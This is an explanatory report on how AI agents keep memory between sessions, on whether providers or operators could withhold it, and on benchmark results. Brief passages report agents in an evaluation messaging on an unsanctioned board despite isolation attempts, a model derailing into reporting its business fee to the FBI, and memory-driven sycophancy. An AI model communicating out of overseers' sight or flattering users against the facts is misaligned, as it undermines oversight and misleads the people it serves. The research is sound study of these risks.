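After a year, the notes will not fit into 2,000 tokens, so the software has to choose among them. The usual method is to have a separate model convert each stored passage into a vector, and then do the same to the new request. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

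score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

q is the request's vector, d is the passage's, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The software calculates q · d by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts are mostly unrelated.

Suppose each vector had only two entries, one for food and one for premises. The organiser asks whether the caterer's price includes dinner, which gives the vector (3, 1). The note "The caterer's quote covers only lunch" has the vector (4, 1), and "The town hall is booked" has (1, 4). The caterer's note scores 13 / (√10 × √17), or 0.997, and the town hall's scores 7 / (√10 × √17), or 0.54. The software would insert the caterer's note first, then the next highest-scoring notes until it reached the limit. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, which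 don't have such neat labels.

Searching by similarity of meaning works poorly for things like invoice numbers, so OpenClaw combines the vector score with a keyword-matching score. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average.

Retrieval works better for answering questions about the past than for continuing a plan. The Monday program's task is to take the next step in planning the conference, and the wording of that task doesn't much resemble a note like "two speakers have not replied". A search could return five general passages about the conference and miss the one the program needs to decide what to do. OpenClaw reduces this problem by loading the short file of decisions every time and searching the older daily notes only when needed.

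Designs also differ in whether the model or the software around it retrieves past chats. Willison reported in September 2025 that Claude had two tools for searching a user's past chats and used them only when the user referred to earlier conversations. ChatGPT's software inserted details from past chats at the start of every conversation.

### A model that manages its own store

A developer can also let the model decide what to save and look up. The best-known early example is *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which appeared when the original GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at once. It borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains.

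MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, it keeps a database of every past message and another for longer texts. When the window is, say, 70% full, the software adds a warning so the model can save what it may need later. When the window is full, the software replaces some of the messages, perhaps half, with a summary, but the model can still search for the originals. The model edits its notes, saves information and searches the databases through function calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the software carries out.

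Packer and colleagues gave GPT-4 external memory without training it for the task. They described the memory stores and functions in the model's instructions, and GPT-4 then correctly answered 92.5% of a set of questions about earlier chats, compared with 32.1% when it had only a summary of them.

MemGPT's origin also suggests that a provider could not prevent added memory by shrinking the context window. MemGPT was built for windows of about 8,000 tokens, and a window too small to hold 2,000 tokens of notes would be useless for most work.

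Leaving the decisions to the model can cause it to miss facts it has saved. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness", in which an agent has moved a fact out of its context window and nothing left in the window indicates that the fact exists. Such failures tend to go unnoticed because the agent answers without the fact. To find the cause, a developer needs detailed logs of what the agent saved and looked up, which few systems keep.

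MemGPT later became a product called Letta. According to *Context Cartography* (2026), Letta keeps a core set of notes in the context window at all times, reorganises the rest in the background, and can keep a version history of its notes, as programmers do with code.

Anthropic's memory tool is a current version of the same idea. To add it, the developer puts one line in her request, and the model can then issue commands to view, create, edit, add to, delete or rename files in a memory folder. Anthropic provides ready-made code in two programming languages that keeps the folder on the developer's own disk. It offers the tool with all its current models.

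The developer's software only has to return text in reply to each request, so it can store the model's "files" in another form. Supermemory, a company that sells memory storage, gives developers code that turns each file command into an operation on its own database. A command to create a file of user preferences, for example, creates a document in that database. Anthropic has advised developers to cap the size of files, delete those that nobody has opened for a long time, and strip out sensitive information, but each developer decides whether to do so.

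### Starting the next session

All three designs give a later session something to read, but none of them starts that session. Without a timer, the assistant does nothing until the user returns, however good its notes are.

Open-source assistants now come with timers. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up the assistant creates a scheduled check that runs every 30 minutes by default in the agent's main conversation. A user can change the schedule, delete the check, or run it with a fresh context each time. Hermes also offers both options, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. A recurring instruction can continue the current conversation, or a scheduled job can open a new session each time it runs.

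OpenClaw lets each scheduled job keep a short private note, which the software includes in every run and the agent can update while it works. A job could therefore start a new session with an empty conversation every half hour and still count how many reminders it had sent. By the definitions used here, each of those sessions has persistent memory, although a user looking at the setting for a fresh context might reasonably think otherwise.

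OpenClaw also warns users not to rely on notes as a safeguard. An assistant can record that the organiser must approve any payment, but the note only informs the next session and does not stop it from paying without approval. To prevent that, the user needs approval settings or limits on what the assistant can access.

### What each level of withholding would stop

A provider can withhold memory in training, in its consumer app or at its developer interface. Each choice limits memory, but usually less than the word "withholding" suggests.

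| Where the provider withholds memory | What that stops | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training, by giving no practice at keeping notes | Some of the skill that elaborate stores need, and perhaps the habit of saving notes unasked | Ask for notes in plain words, or have another model write them |
| Consumer app, by saving no notes and ignoring past chats | Memory that builds up without any effort from the user | Paste in a summary or upload a file of notes |
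| Developer interface, by offering no memory tool, stores or saved conversations | Ready-made storage, and official memory for agents that run on the provider's servers | Run a program like the one above |
| Release of an open-weight model with none of these features | Nothing, once people have the weights | Everything above, and retrain the model |

Withholding memory has the most effect in the consumer app, because most users won't write a program to add it. It also works well where the provider runs the whole scaffold, because the provider controls the disk and the timer as well as the model. At the developer interface, it would mainly make programmers spend some time adding memory themselves.

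A provider could go further and search the requests it receives for notes, but notes have no distinguishing mark. Willison quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who wrote in 2025 that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" in a language model's input. They were writing about security, but the same is true here. A model can learn to treat a developer's instructions differently from a user's message, but the developer still chooses what to put in both.

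The provider has some clues that a customer is adding memory. Requests that begin with the same long text, changed slightly from day to day, might contain notes, and requests at exact half-hour intervals probably come from a timer. But a shop's assistant also starts every conversation with the same returns policy, which someone edits now and then, and a weather service sends requests on a schedule. To tell a progress log from a handbook, the provider would have to judge what the text is for, and the organiser's notes could just as well be the minutes of a committee meeting.

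Even if a provider can't detect every violation, it could ban added memory in its terms of service, and large businesses would probably comply because they could lose their contracts. Such a ban would be hard to write, though. A developer who includes a customer's order history in a request is supplying information that outlasts a session, and a ban broad enough to cover that would forbid most customer service.

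Even terms of service are hard to enforce for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. The provider receives no requests to inspect and has no account to close. The outline above would work unchanged, with `model` running on the same computer as the notes. If every company with a closed model agreed to withhold memory, developers who wanted it could still switch to the best open-weight model, though they might lose some quality.

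The operator, who runs the scaffold, is therefore best placed to withhold memory. She can deny the agent any place to write, erase its files after each run, and leave out the timer. OpenClaw already skips its automatic note-saving in sessions where the user has given the assistant read-only access or no access. But the operator is usually also the person who wants the agent to remember. A rule for operators could work in a hospital or a bank, where someone checks compliance, but it would probably work much less well on a hobbyist's laptop.

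### Whether training could withhold the skill

Anyone can attach a memory store to a model, but the model still has to use it well, and a provider might hope to leave that skill out of training. In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) argue that models are not inherently able to decide what to store, how to organise it and when to update it. Long instructions help only partly and can confuse small models.

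Their remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. The model read a long series of conversations piece by piece. After each piece it could add, change or delete entries in a store made up of a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. A search program then picked entries from the finished store, and a separate model, whose weights stayed fixed, used them to answer questions about the conversations. The reward for each action was

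r = r₁ + r₂ + β·r₃ + γ·r₄,

where r₁ measures how many answers were right, r₂ is the share of the model's memory commands that ran without errors, r₃ rewards a short store, and r₄ is the share of entries that another model judged suitable for their place. The constants β and γ set how much the last two count. For brevity, r₃ is 1 minus the length of the store divided by the length of the conversations, so squeezing 30,000 tokens into 1,500 scores 0.95.

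Wang and colleagues found that this training clearly improved on existing memory systems, including on conversations more than 13 times as long as those in training, so there is a skill to withhold. But they tested recall from a fairly elaborate store, whereas the organiser's assistant only needs to keep one page up to date. They also explain that untrained systems depend on the model's general ability to follow instructions and use tools. Providers have strong reasons to improve both, and the paper's example of a leading model that struggled, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

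Much of note-keeping also takes the same skills as ordinary office work. An assistant that can turn a long email thread into a list of decisions can write notes for its next session, and one that can read a colleague's handover notes can use them. A provider could train its model to refuse requests for "notes for your next session", but it would still have to let the model write meeting minutes, and removing the underlying ability would ruin the product.

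A developer can also get the note-writing skill from a separate model. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one model wrote the notes and another answered the questions. A developer could have a small open-weight model keep the notes and a much more capable commercial model read them. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which compares several memory systems, treats these trained note-writers as one option alongside systems that rely on instructions alone. It left the note-writer that Wang and colleagues released, which has only about 4 billion parameters, out of a test on websites because the web pages and the stored notes did not fit together in the model's context window.

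Training might influence habits more than ability. A model trained to save its progress routinely may look for a place to write notes even when nobody has asked for them. A model without that practice would more likely keep notes only when its instructions or scaffold called for them. The difference matters to people who worry about models pursuing aims that no user set, because those aims depend on notes that nobody requested. The effect of training on these habits is a guess, since none of these experiments measured how often a model writes notes unprompted.

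### Output that returns as input

Even if nobody has added a memory, information can pass between sessions through reingestion, when a model's earlier output comes back as input. Salem and colleagues point out that a different person may bring the output back, and a different model may receive it. They concede that it is hard to say how common reingestion is overall, but they cite executives at Microsoft and Google who estimate that AI wrote or helped write 20–30% of new code.

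The organiser might use reingestion by asking a new session to revise the programme that an earlier session drafted. The assistant can continue from the date, hall and speakers listed there. The programme doesn't include the fact that the caterer's quote leaves out dinner, because that doesn't belong in a programme. Documents like this preserve finished work quite well, but they preserve plans only if someone wrote them down.

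Salem and colleagues use the term implicit memory more narrowly, for a model's ability to keep information across separate sessions by putting it into its output and recovering it when it later receives that output as input. They distinguish cases where a person induces this, through training or instructions, from cases where a model starts doing it spontaneously. They acknowledge that current models are "not yet at this stage" for the spontaneous kind, but expect that long tasks, repeated self-revision and work among several agents could eventually reward it.

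For now, reingestion weakens the case for withholding memory only a little, since the evidence does not suggest that models use ordinary documents to pursue aims of their own. Agents with tools can also write in shared places where other agents will read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the AI-testing organisation METR, that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. They did so despite what Cybersecurity Dive describes as attempts to keep them isolated. Switching off a memory feature does not close such places, so the operator has to find out where its agents can write, and then block those places or clear them between sessions.

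## How much long tasks depend on memory between sessions

To measure how much a long task depends on memory, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a memory store, because scores also reflect the model's general ability. Several teams did this in 2026. Some found no benefit, while one found that inherited notes raised success from one run in twelve to eleven in twelve. Much of the difference between these results seems to depend on whether a new session can find what it needs outside the store.

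### Tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 701 tasks that an agent has to complete over several sessions. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products one at a time, and each has to work with the earlier ones, so it must know which camera body it bought before it can choose a lens. In other tasks, it plans a group trip as more travellers join, searches the web as conditions are added, or works through a long derivation in mathematics or physics. Between sessions, the agent keeps only what its memory system passes on, which may be full transcripts of earlier sessions, passages retrieved from them, or notes written by a memory product.

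Averaged over the five kinds of task, a small OpenAI model finished 16% of tasks when it had the full transcripts, 12–14% with each of five memory products, and 17–20% with each of four retrieval systems. Retrieval helped most in web search, where a single subtask could fill more than 120,000 tokens. There the model finished 28% of tasks with a plain keyword search of the old transcripts, compared with 6% when it had the full transcripts.

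Every agent in this comparison had its history in some form, so the figures can't show what a memory store adds over having nothing. They do show that keeping information isn't enough. No system completed any group's travel plan. When He and colleagues sorted the travellers' requirements by the length of the chain of earlier decisions behind each one, agents with full transcripts met 48% of those with the shortest chains and 15% of those with the longest, although all the earlier decisions were in the context window.

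Results on the travel tasks also depend heavily on the model. With the same keyword search, the small OpenAI model met 45% of the individual requirements. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the test with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, which earned no more than 4% partial credit under any memory design. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, met 89% with full transcripts but only 12–47% when a memory product or retrieval system selected its input. It still did not complete any group's plan.

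In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four memory set-ups on these tasks, using the same model for each. One was the product of MemoryLake, the company that ran the comparison and sells memory storage. It solved 12 of 20 physics problems, compared with 9 for full transcripts, and 9 of 40 mathematics problems, compared with 8 for a rival product, Mem0. The researchers acknowledge that the confidence intervals overlap. In travel planning, full transcripts earned more partial credit than MemoryLake's product.

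*AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks done in the same session as the relevant history with tasks done in a new session. An agent that controls a simulated spacecraft reads 30 turns of history and then carries out a task, and software scores the result. When the history and task shared a session, three memory products and plain retrieval all raised the agent's average score, and the products had no clear advantage over retrieval. When the task came in a new session, Mem0 beat retrieval by about 12 points.

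The gains were larger for remembering standing instructions and reusing earlier results than for keeping track of a changing situation. In one task, the agent has to stow a supply line, and the history may record either that someone connected the line or only that someone planned to. If the line is connected, the agent has to disconnect it first, so a note that confuses the plan with the action leads to the wrong step.

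### Experience that a fresh session would have to repeat

The largest gains were in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape and dig for materials. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) had three current models each play with and without a memory folder. The folder held a log of the model's past steps and pictures, and the model could write notes, plans and reusable scripts in it.

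The first task, mining a diamond starting from nothing, has 10 milestones, and the second, which leads towards killing a dragon, has 24. Without the folder, GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.3 milestones on each task. With the folder, it reached all 10 on the first and averaged 16 on the second. The folder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.0 to 9.7 on the first task and from 6.0 to 10.7 on the second. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs.

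A dragon run lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent's history outgrows its context window long before the end. The run is still one session by the definitions used here, so these gains mostly show the value of notes within a long session. Another experiment in the same paper separates the value of notes within a task from their value across tasks. The models worked through 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits, and Su and colleagues ran a version in which the models could use the folder during each task but carry nothing to the next.

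| Model | No folder | Folder within each task only | Folder carried from task to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.267 | 0.413 | 0.440 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping records during a task. Carrying those records over to the next task accounted for 8% to 16% of the gain, which for two of the three models is about the size of the variation between runs. Deleting the records after every task would have made little difference here, because the 25 tasks were separate jobs.

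Memory between sessions mattered much more when the next job needed a particular fact. Su and colleagues had an agent explore a Minecraft world, then gave its memory to new agents and asked them to find iron, diamond or gold in the same world. With the full memory, 11 of 12 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 12 without it. Some agents received a copy of the memory saved before the first agent had found the ore they needed. They did no better than agents with no memory, so general familiarity with the world was not enough.

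New agents also inherited scripts that an earlier agent had written, such as a routine for cutting steps into rock. With the scripts, they made an iron shield in 1,705 steps instead of 2,422, cooked meat in 476 instead of 640, and climbed out of a hole in 1,867 instead of 2,010. Every run succeeded with or without them, so the benefit of memory here was less repeated work.

Agents that operate a phone show a similar pattern. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) reports a 40-task test of Agent-S2, an agent that normally saves tips and shortcuts from earlier attempts. Given three tries at each task, it completed 18 tasks with those tips and 10 without. When it also lost its short-term memory, which holds information during a task, the number it completed on a single try fell from 11 to 2. The agent could therefore still work without lessons from earlier attempts, though less well, but it could hardly work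 without keeping track of the current task.

Which experiences an agent retrieves also matters. In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and used feedback from its tasks to learn which stored experiences were worth retrieving. They report better results than other leading methods on four sets of tasks, including household chores in a text game and difficult exam questions.

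### Why coding agents gain less

Software has been the main testing ground for memory products, and the gains there are small. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used real changes from 12 Python projects. A coding agent first worked through earlier tasks from the same project while a memory system recorded its work. It then attempted a new task, with or without those records.

With web access and no memory system, the agent solved 93% of the tasks, often because it found the published fix online. The researchers had to block search engines and code-hosting sites before they could measure the effect of memory. With those sites blocked, the agent solved 73%.

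They then focused on 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. In new runs without memory, it solved 35.3% of them. With a memory system called A-Mem and a history of related tasks, it solved 40.4%. Memory added 11.4 points from tasks the agent would otherwise have failed, and removed 6.3 points from tasks it would otherwise have solved. Most of these new failures happened because the agent reused an earlier approach without checking that it still applied.

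With the raw records of 13 to 35 earlier tasks in view, the agent needed 113 steps per task instead of 185, apparently because the records included how it had worked as well as what it had concluded. But each run processed about 33 million input tokens, compared with 6.5 million for A-Mem, and the agent solved slightly fewer tasks.

*VibeMemBench* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, found even less benefit from memory, although its design should have favoured it. The benchmark includes only tasks for which some earlier experience had already helped one model. When the researchers gave the same experience to five other models, four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points and one did not change, but the uncertainty range for each figure includes zero. They then tested four memory systems that had to find useful experience themselves, with three models each.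 In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did no better than with memory switched off. The only difference clearly not due to chance was a loss of 5.5 points.

The instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session have had similarly modest effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that they raised cost and the number of steps for four common agents. Files written by a model lowered success slightly and files written by developers raised it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of three Python projects, detected no improvement in correctness, though it could have missed an improvement of up to 10 or 15 points. One way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary full test runs.

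Most of these files hold no log of progress. The coding tasks are also self-contained, so an agent can finish each one in a single session. These experiments therefore measure whether lessons from old jobs help with a new one, rather than what a session needs to take over a half-finished job.

### Whole projects built by fresh sessions

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, as he described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

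The scaffold was a simple loop. Whenever a session ended, the loop started another in a clean environment, with the same instructions and no conversation from earlier sessions. The instances shared information only through the project's files. The code showed what the compiler could already do, and progress files recorded its current status. An instance claimed a task by adding a small text file to a particular folder, so that the others would leave that task alone. An instance stuck on a bug often kept a running list of the approaches that had failed.

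Carlini supplied the goal, the loop and most of the testing, and he stepped in when the setup stopped working. Once the instances began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compiled only a random share, which gave different instances different bugs to fix. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

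The compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with every optimisation switched off. No second team with a better memory system did the same work, so the project can't show how much time the team lost to fresh starts. A compiler also suits this way of working unusually well, since it has a precise specification and large public sets of tests.

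Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how agents failed in simpler setups. Asked to build a copy of a chat website, an agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half built and nothing written down. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent in a new session would see that much of the site worked and conclude that the job was finished.

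Anthropic addressed this with the kind of checklist and progress file described earlier. In the first session, the model listed more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and in each later session it worked on one of them. The list recorded the goal as well as the progress, so the model could read it and see how much was missing. These are the company's observations of its own system, not a controlled comparison.

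A progress file is a memory store under the definitions used here, so both projects relied on persistent memory, though neither needed a memory product. To withhold that memory, an operator would have had to stop the agents from saving their work.

### State in the work and state in experience

A new session can learn roughly where a programming job stands by reading the code and running the tests. It can do the same with a half-written report or a draft conference programme by reading the draft. Because the work itself records most of the progress, a separate memory store adds only a little speed and perhaps a few lessons from earlier sessions. That probably explains why coding agents gained only a few points from memory.

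Other information leaves no trace in the finished work. Code doesn't show which repairs someone tried and abandoned. A Minecraft world contains the ore, but only an agent that has explored it knows where to dig. A client's habit of never reading attachments may not be written down anywhere. An assistant that starts a session without this information has to learn it again or ask someone who remembers.

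| What the next session needs | How a fresh session could recover it | What it costs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a program work | Run the tests | Minutes of computing |
| Which repairs have already failed | Try them again | The time the first attempts took |
| Where the ore is | Explore again | Most runs fail before finding it |
| Whether a payment went out | Look in the bank account, if it has access | One query, or a question to the user |
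| What a client dislikes | Ask her, or annoy her again | Her patience |

Experience becomes part of the work when someone writes it down. The compiler instances did this each time they listed a failed approach, and later instances could read the list. Agents that can write files can do this for almost anything, provided they recognise at the time that a detail will matter. People often don't, as with the traveller who would not have thought to mention her views on seating.

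None of these experiments followed an assistant that served a real client for months, so the last row of the table extrapolates from the Minecraft and phone results. OpenAI's recall scores show whether an assistant used a preference, but not how much that improved a client's work.

The distinction also affects which unwanted aims withholding a memory store would restrain. If an assistant pursued such an aim through small changes to a program, its progress would be saved in the program, whereas the assistant in the earlier example needs a password from a previous session.

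### Records that agents have and do not use

A memory store helps only if the agent acts on its contents. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Each task was simple, such as ordering stock, setting prices or paying a daily fee. The models saw only the most recent part of their history, but they had tools for keeping and searching notes.

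Performance often deteriorated anyway. Models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. In one run, a model decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

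Those models date from early 2025. Current models are far more capable but still have trouble running a business over a long period. *AutoVend* (2026) put five agents in charge of 20 machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where restocking takes time and money. Four of the five did worse than fixed stock-management rules. The test did not compare agents with and without memory, so it can't show whether better notes would have helped.

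*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their behaviour after an experience without being reminded of it. In one group of tasks, the model learns an unusual rule, such as a command whose inputs come in reverse order, and has to follow it after 15 distracting exchanges. In another, a diagnostic tool fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase. When the phrase comes up again after some unrelated questions, the model should choose a different tool or warn the user. A third group tests whether an evocative passage influences the model's later creative writing.

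Of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score at 65.3%, and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. Five doctoral students in computer science scored 100%. Models succeeded 75% of the time when they had to adopt a preference, but only 17.6% of the time when they had to hold back from something.

The overall score calls for some caution because a third of it comes from the creative writing tasks, where another model rates how evident the earlier passage is in the writing. The 17 models all scored between 42 and 52 on that scale, and it isn't obvious that a higher score is better for an assistant. The best result on rule-following alone was about 77%.

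Adding memory had mixed effects. Qin and colleagues compared three agents that have memory systems with their underlying models. The overall score rose by 3.9 points for one agent and 2.3 for another, but fell by 2.1 for the third, MEM1. MEM1 was much better than its underlying model at avoiding tools that had failed (63% versus 36%), but worse at following rules (27% versus 51%).

The researchers also tried an ideal store, in which they saved the right fact for each task by hand. DeepSeek-R1's overall score rose from 65% to 74%, but nearly all of that gain came from the creative writing tasks. Its score for avoiding failing tools stayed at about 70%, while that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36% to 76%.

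Each item in this test is only about 500 tokens long, so the whole experience fits easily in the context window. The models still acted as if the relevant text weren't there, and a memory store couldn't fix that by supplying the text again. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effects of losing information between sessions. It also used models from 2024 and 2025, so today's scores may well be higher.

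### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, the testing organisation. METR records how long people with the relevant skills take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person eight hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

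Each attempt starts with the task and ends with an answer, and the agent brings no notes from previous attempts, so each attempt is one session by the definitions used here. The agent can save files on the computer it is using, and if the scaffold summarises earlier steps when the window fills, the result also reflects how well the model works from a summary. The files and summaries are both memory within a session, so a horizon measures how much a model can do before memory between sessions matters.

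Withholding memory therefore has less effect on models that can do longer tasks in one session. Suppose a job takes a skilled person 40 hours and divides neatly into parts. A model that can handle one hour of human work per session needs 40 sessions, and information has to be handed over 39 times. A model that can handle eight hours needs five sessions and four handovers, which a person could manage by typing about a page. But if each session has an even chance of success, all five would succeed on the first try only about 3% of the time. Someone, or a good set of tests, has to catch the failures, as Carlini's tests did for the compiler.

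METR's tasks also provide everything the agent needs at the start, so they leave out work that involves waiting for other people. An assistant that could plan the whole conference in one afternoon would still have to wait weeks for the speakers to reply, and would then need access to the invitations, the budget and the draft programme again.

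## Whether accumulated memory changes what a model pursues

When the conference assistant returns to work after waiting three weeks for replies, it first reads its notes to see where the plan stands. The notes may also affect how it treats the organiser and what it tries to achieve. It might agree with her more readily because the notes record her opinions. It might use an old fact where it doesn't belong, such as applying the conference's £18,000 budget to her family holiday. Or it might start working towards something nobody asked for, which is what worries people who would withhold memory.

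Experiments have found that most of the models tested agree with users more and produce more misplaced facts when they have memory. The evidence that memory gives models new aims is weaker, and some of it is anecdotal. The basic test for any of these effects is to give the same model the same request with and without the stored notes. Giving the model the whole earlier conversation, with no memory store, also helps show whether one long session would have had the same effect.

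### Agreeing more with the user

Language models tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it happens even without memory. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse it gets when a model can read a user's stored beliefs. They used a language model to generate questions that call for a neutral answer, and paired each with a list of 4 to 16 statements about an invented user. They put the list in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message, because commercial assistants usually place memories there.

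Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how much the memories had improperly influenced it, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a failure. The benchmark has 200 questions of this kind, 200 that test whether a model brings up an irrelevant memory, and 100 that test whether it uses a helpful one. Each of the 18 models answered the questions in the first two groups three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail a question. Each model answered the questions in the last group once.

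| Model | Swayed by the user's stored beliefs | Used an irrelevant memory | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 86% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than a user should expect in everyday chats, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and kept the ones that did. Counting three answers instead of one also raises the rates. With one answer, the median falls to about 87% for stored beliefs and 28% for irrelevant memories. The grader agreed with a human annotator on whether an answer had failed in only about 78% of the cases they both graded.

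Two control experiments suggest that the memories caused most of the failures. When five of the models answered the sycophancy questions with no memories, they failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because the grader could still see the memories and might have marked an answer down for matching a belief the model had never read. In the other control, the researchers replaced each user's memories with someone else's on a sample of 50 questions. Failure rates that had ranged from 59% to 100% fell to between 6% and 42%. A list of personal facts in the prompt therefore makes a model sycophantic only if it includes a belief that bears on the question.

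For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each, and condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

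Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. A memory profile raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively, while the full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a company could reduce the effect by rewording that instruction, without deleting any stored information.

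The other two models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic after reading the full conversations, but its rate did not change significantly with a profile. Its rate also rose by 15 points after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile, so memory does not always make a model agree more.

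### A stored belief compared with the full conversation

If the full conversation has little effect but a memory profile has a large one, the problem may arise when software decides what to save. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating short conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception and an assistant replies. A model then answered a question on the same subject after seeing no conversation, the full conversation, or what one of three commercial memory products had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

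| What GPT-5.2 saw before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral dilemmas came from a collection that excludes controversial cases, so the right answer was fairly clear. GPT-5.2 still got only 56% of these two-way choices right with Mem0's memories, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the mistaken answer in 1.6% of cases after reading the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The increases for GPT-5.2 were small on science and medicine, perhaps because a model that knows the facts well gives less weight to what the user thinks.

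Mem0 condensed each moral conversation to about 47 tokens, or a sentence or two. It usually recorded what the user believed and left out the assistant's objection. When Bensal and colleagues changed the assistant in the conversations from supportive to critical, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user explicitly accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

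Sycophancy depends on how the software introduces the text to the model as well as on what it saves. Across the tests on moral dilemmas, models that read the full conversation under a minimal prompt were sycophantic 12.6% of the time. The rate was 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as stored memories, and 31.2% when the model read extracted memories under that prompt.

Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said. The rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation. Accuracy on a separate test of recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. They warned that their summaries had no mechanism for reconciling old and new information, so the results might get worse as a user's history grew.

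Stored beliefs move a model towards the user's view whether that view is true or false, so they can also make answers better. When the invented user held the correct view, models that had been wrong without memory switched to the right answer in 72–87% of the moral dilemmas and 38–43% of the science questions.

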